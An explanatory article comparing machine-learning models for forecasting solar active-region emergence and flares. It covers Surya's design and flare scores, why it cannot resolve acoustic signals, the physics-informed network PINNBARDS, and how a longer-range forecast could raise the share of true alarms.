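Surya has 366 million learned weights, about 63 times as many as EarlyDetect. It takes in full-resolution SDO images in 13 channels, which cover ultraviolet light, the magnetic field and surface velocity. Given two sets taken an hour apart, it predicts what the next set will be an hour later. To forecast further ahead, it feeds each prediction back in as input, so errors can build up. The developers trained it on sequences up to five hours long, which reduced its error 12 hours ahead by 17.8 per cent compared with training on single steps.

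NASA describes Surya's emergence task as a 24-hour run of this kind that predicts the intensity and position of new regions. That is twice EarlyDetect's horizon, and Surya can account for activity in neighbouring parts of the disc. But the paper's main results cover only four other tasks: outlining active regions, predicting flares, estimating ultraviolet output and forecasting the solar wind. Without an emergence score, the longer horizon is little evidence of which model gives better warnings. SuryaBench's emergence data come from the same 50 regions as SolARED's, so the two teams could test their models on identical cases.

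Surya probably can't detect the sound waves that EarlyDetect relies on. Its velocity maps are 12 minutes apart, and measurements at an interval Δt can only capture frequencies up to

1 / (2Δt),

which here is about 0.7 mHz, far below the Sun's strongest sound waves. Any early sign of emergence in these inputs would have to come from slower surface flows, the magnetic field or the atmosphere above. If Surya forecast emergence as well as EarlyDetect on the same regions, that would raise doubts about how much the acoustic data contribute.

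Judging by its scores on the flare test, Surya caught about 46 per cent of the periods that contained a strong flare and raised false alarms in about 2 per cent of the others. About 73 per cent of its alarms were correct. By the same calculation, AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, caught 40 per cent of the flaring periods and raised false alarms in 4 per cent of the others, and about half of its alarms were correct. NASA says Surya beat the best existing models by up to 16 per cent, although its three scores in the paper are 22 to 31 per cent higher than AlexNet's. Roy and colleagues describe the flare models as proofs of concept that they haven't optimised for operational use.

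Mausumi Dikpati's team developed PINNBARDS with the Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) as part of her project to forecast emergence weeks ahead. UCAR announced it in February 2026. SwRI quotes Subhamoy Chatterjee, one of the developers, as saying that where and when large, flare-producing regions emerge is "a long-standing problem in heliophysics".

NSF NCAR's *PINNBARDS* describes the system as a physics-informed neural network, meaning that it combines observations with known physical equations. In a typical network of this kind, the loss has the form

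L = L_data + λ L_physics.

L_data measures how badly the output fits the observations, L_physics measures how far it departs from the equations, and λ sets the balance between them. For PINNBARDS, the equations describe how a conducting fluid and a magnetic field affect each other. They are essential because no instrument can observe the deep field directly, and very different fields below the surface might produce similar patterns above it.

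The observations come from SDO/HMI magnetic maps, in which active regions form a wavy band around the Sun in each hemisphere. PINNBARDS uses these bands to reconstruct the magnetic field, the plasma flows, and the bulges and depressions in the layer where the bands originate. UCAR reports that the reconstruction matches the observed bands. This is a useful check, but it doesn't test a forecast, because the bands were also the starting data.

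To make a forecast, the team would start a simulation from the reconstructed state and run it forward. As with weather forecasts, small errors at the start could grow and limit how far ahead the simulation is useful. The team could test the simulation by starting it from a past date and comparing the simulated regions with those that later appeared. The simulation should also do better than simply assuming that new regions will form where recent ones did.

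If PINNBARDS passed such a test, it could make EarlyDetect's alarms more reliable. Suppose EarlyDetect raised 0.004 false alarms per tile per day, well below its rate when tested, so that about 10 per cent of its alarms across the disc were real. If a longer-range forecast could pick out a tenth of the disc where half of all new regions would emerge, about 36 per cent of the alarms inside that area would be real. Forecasters would then have to miss the other half of the regions or accept many more false alarms to find them.
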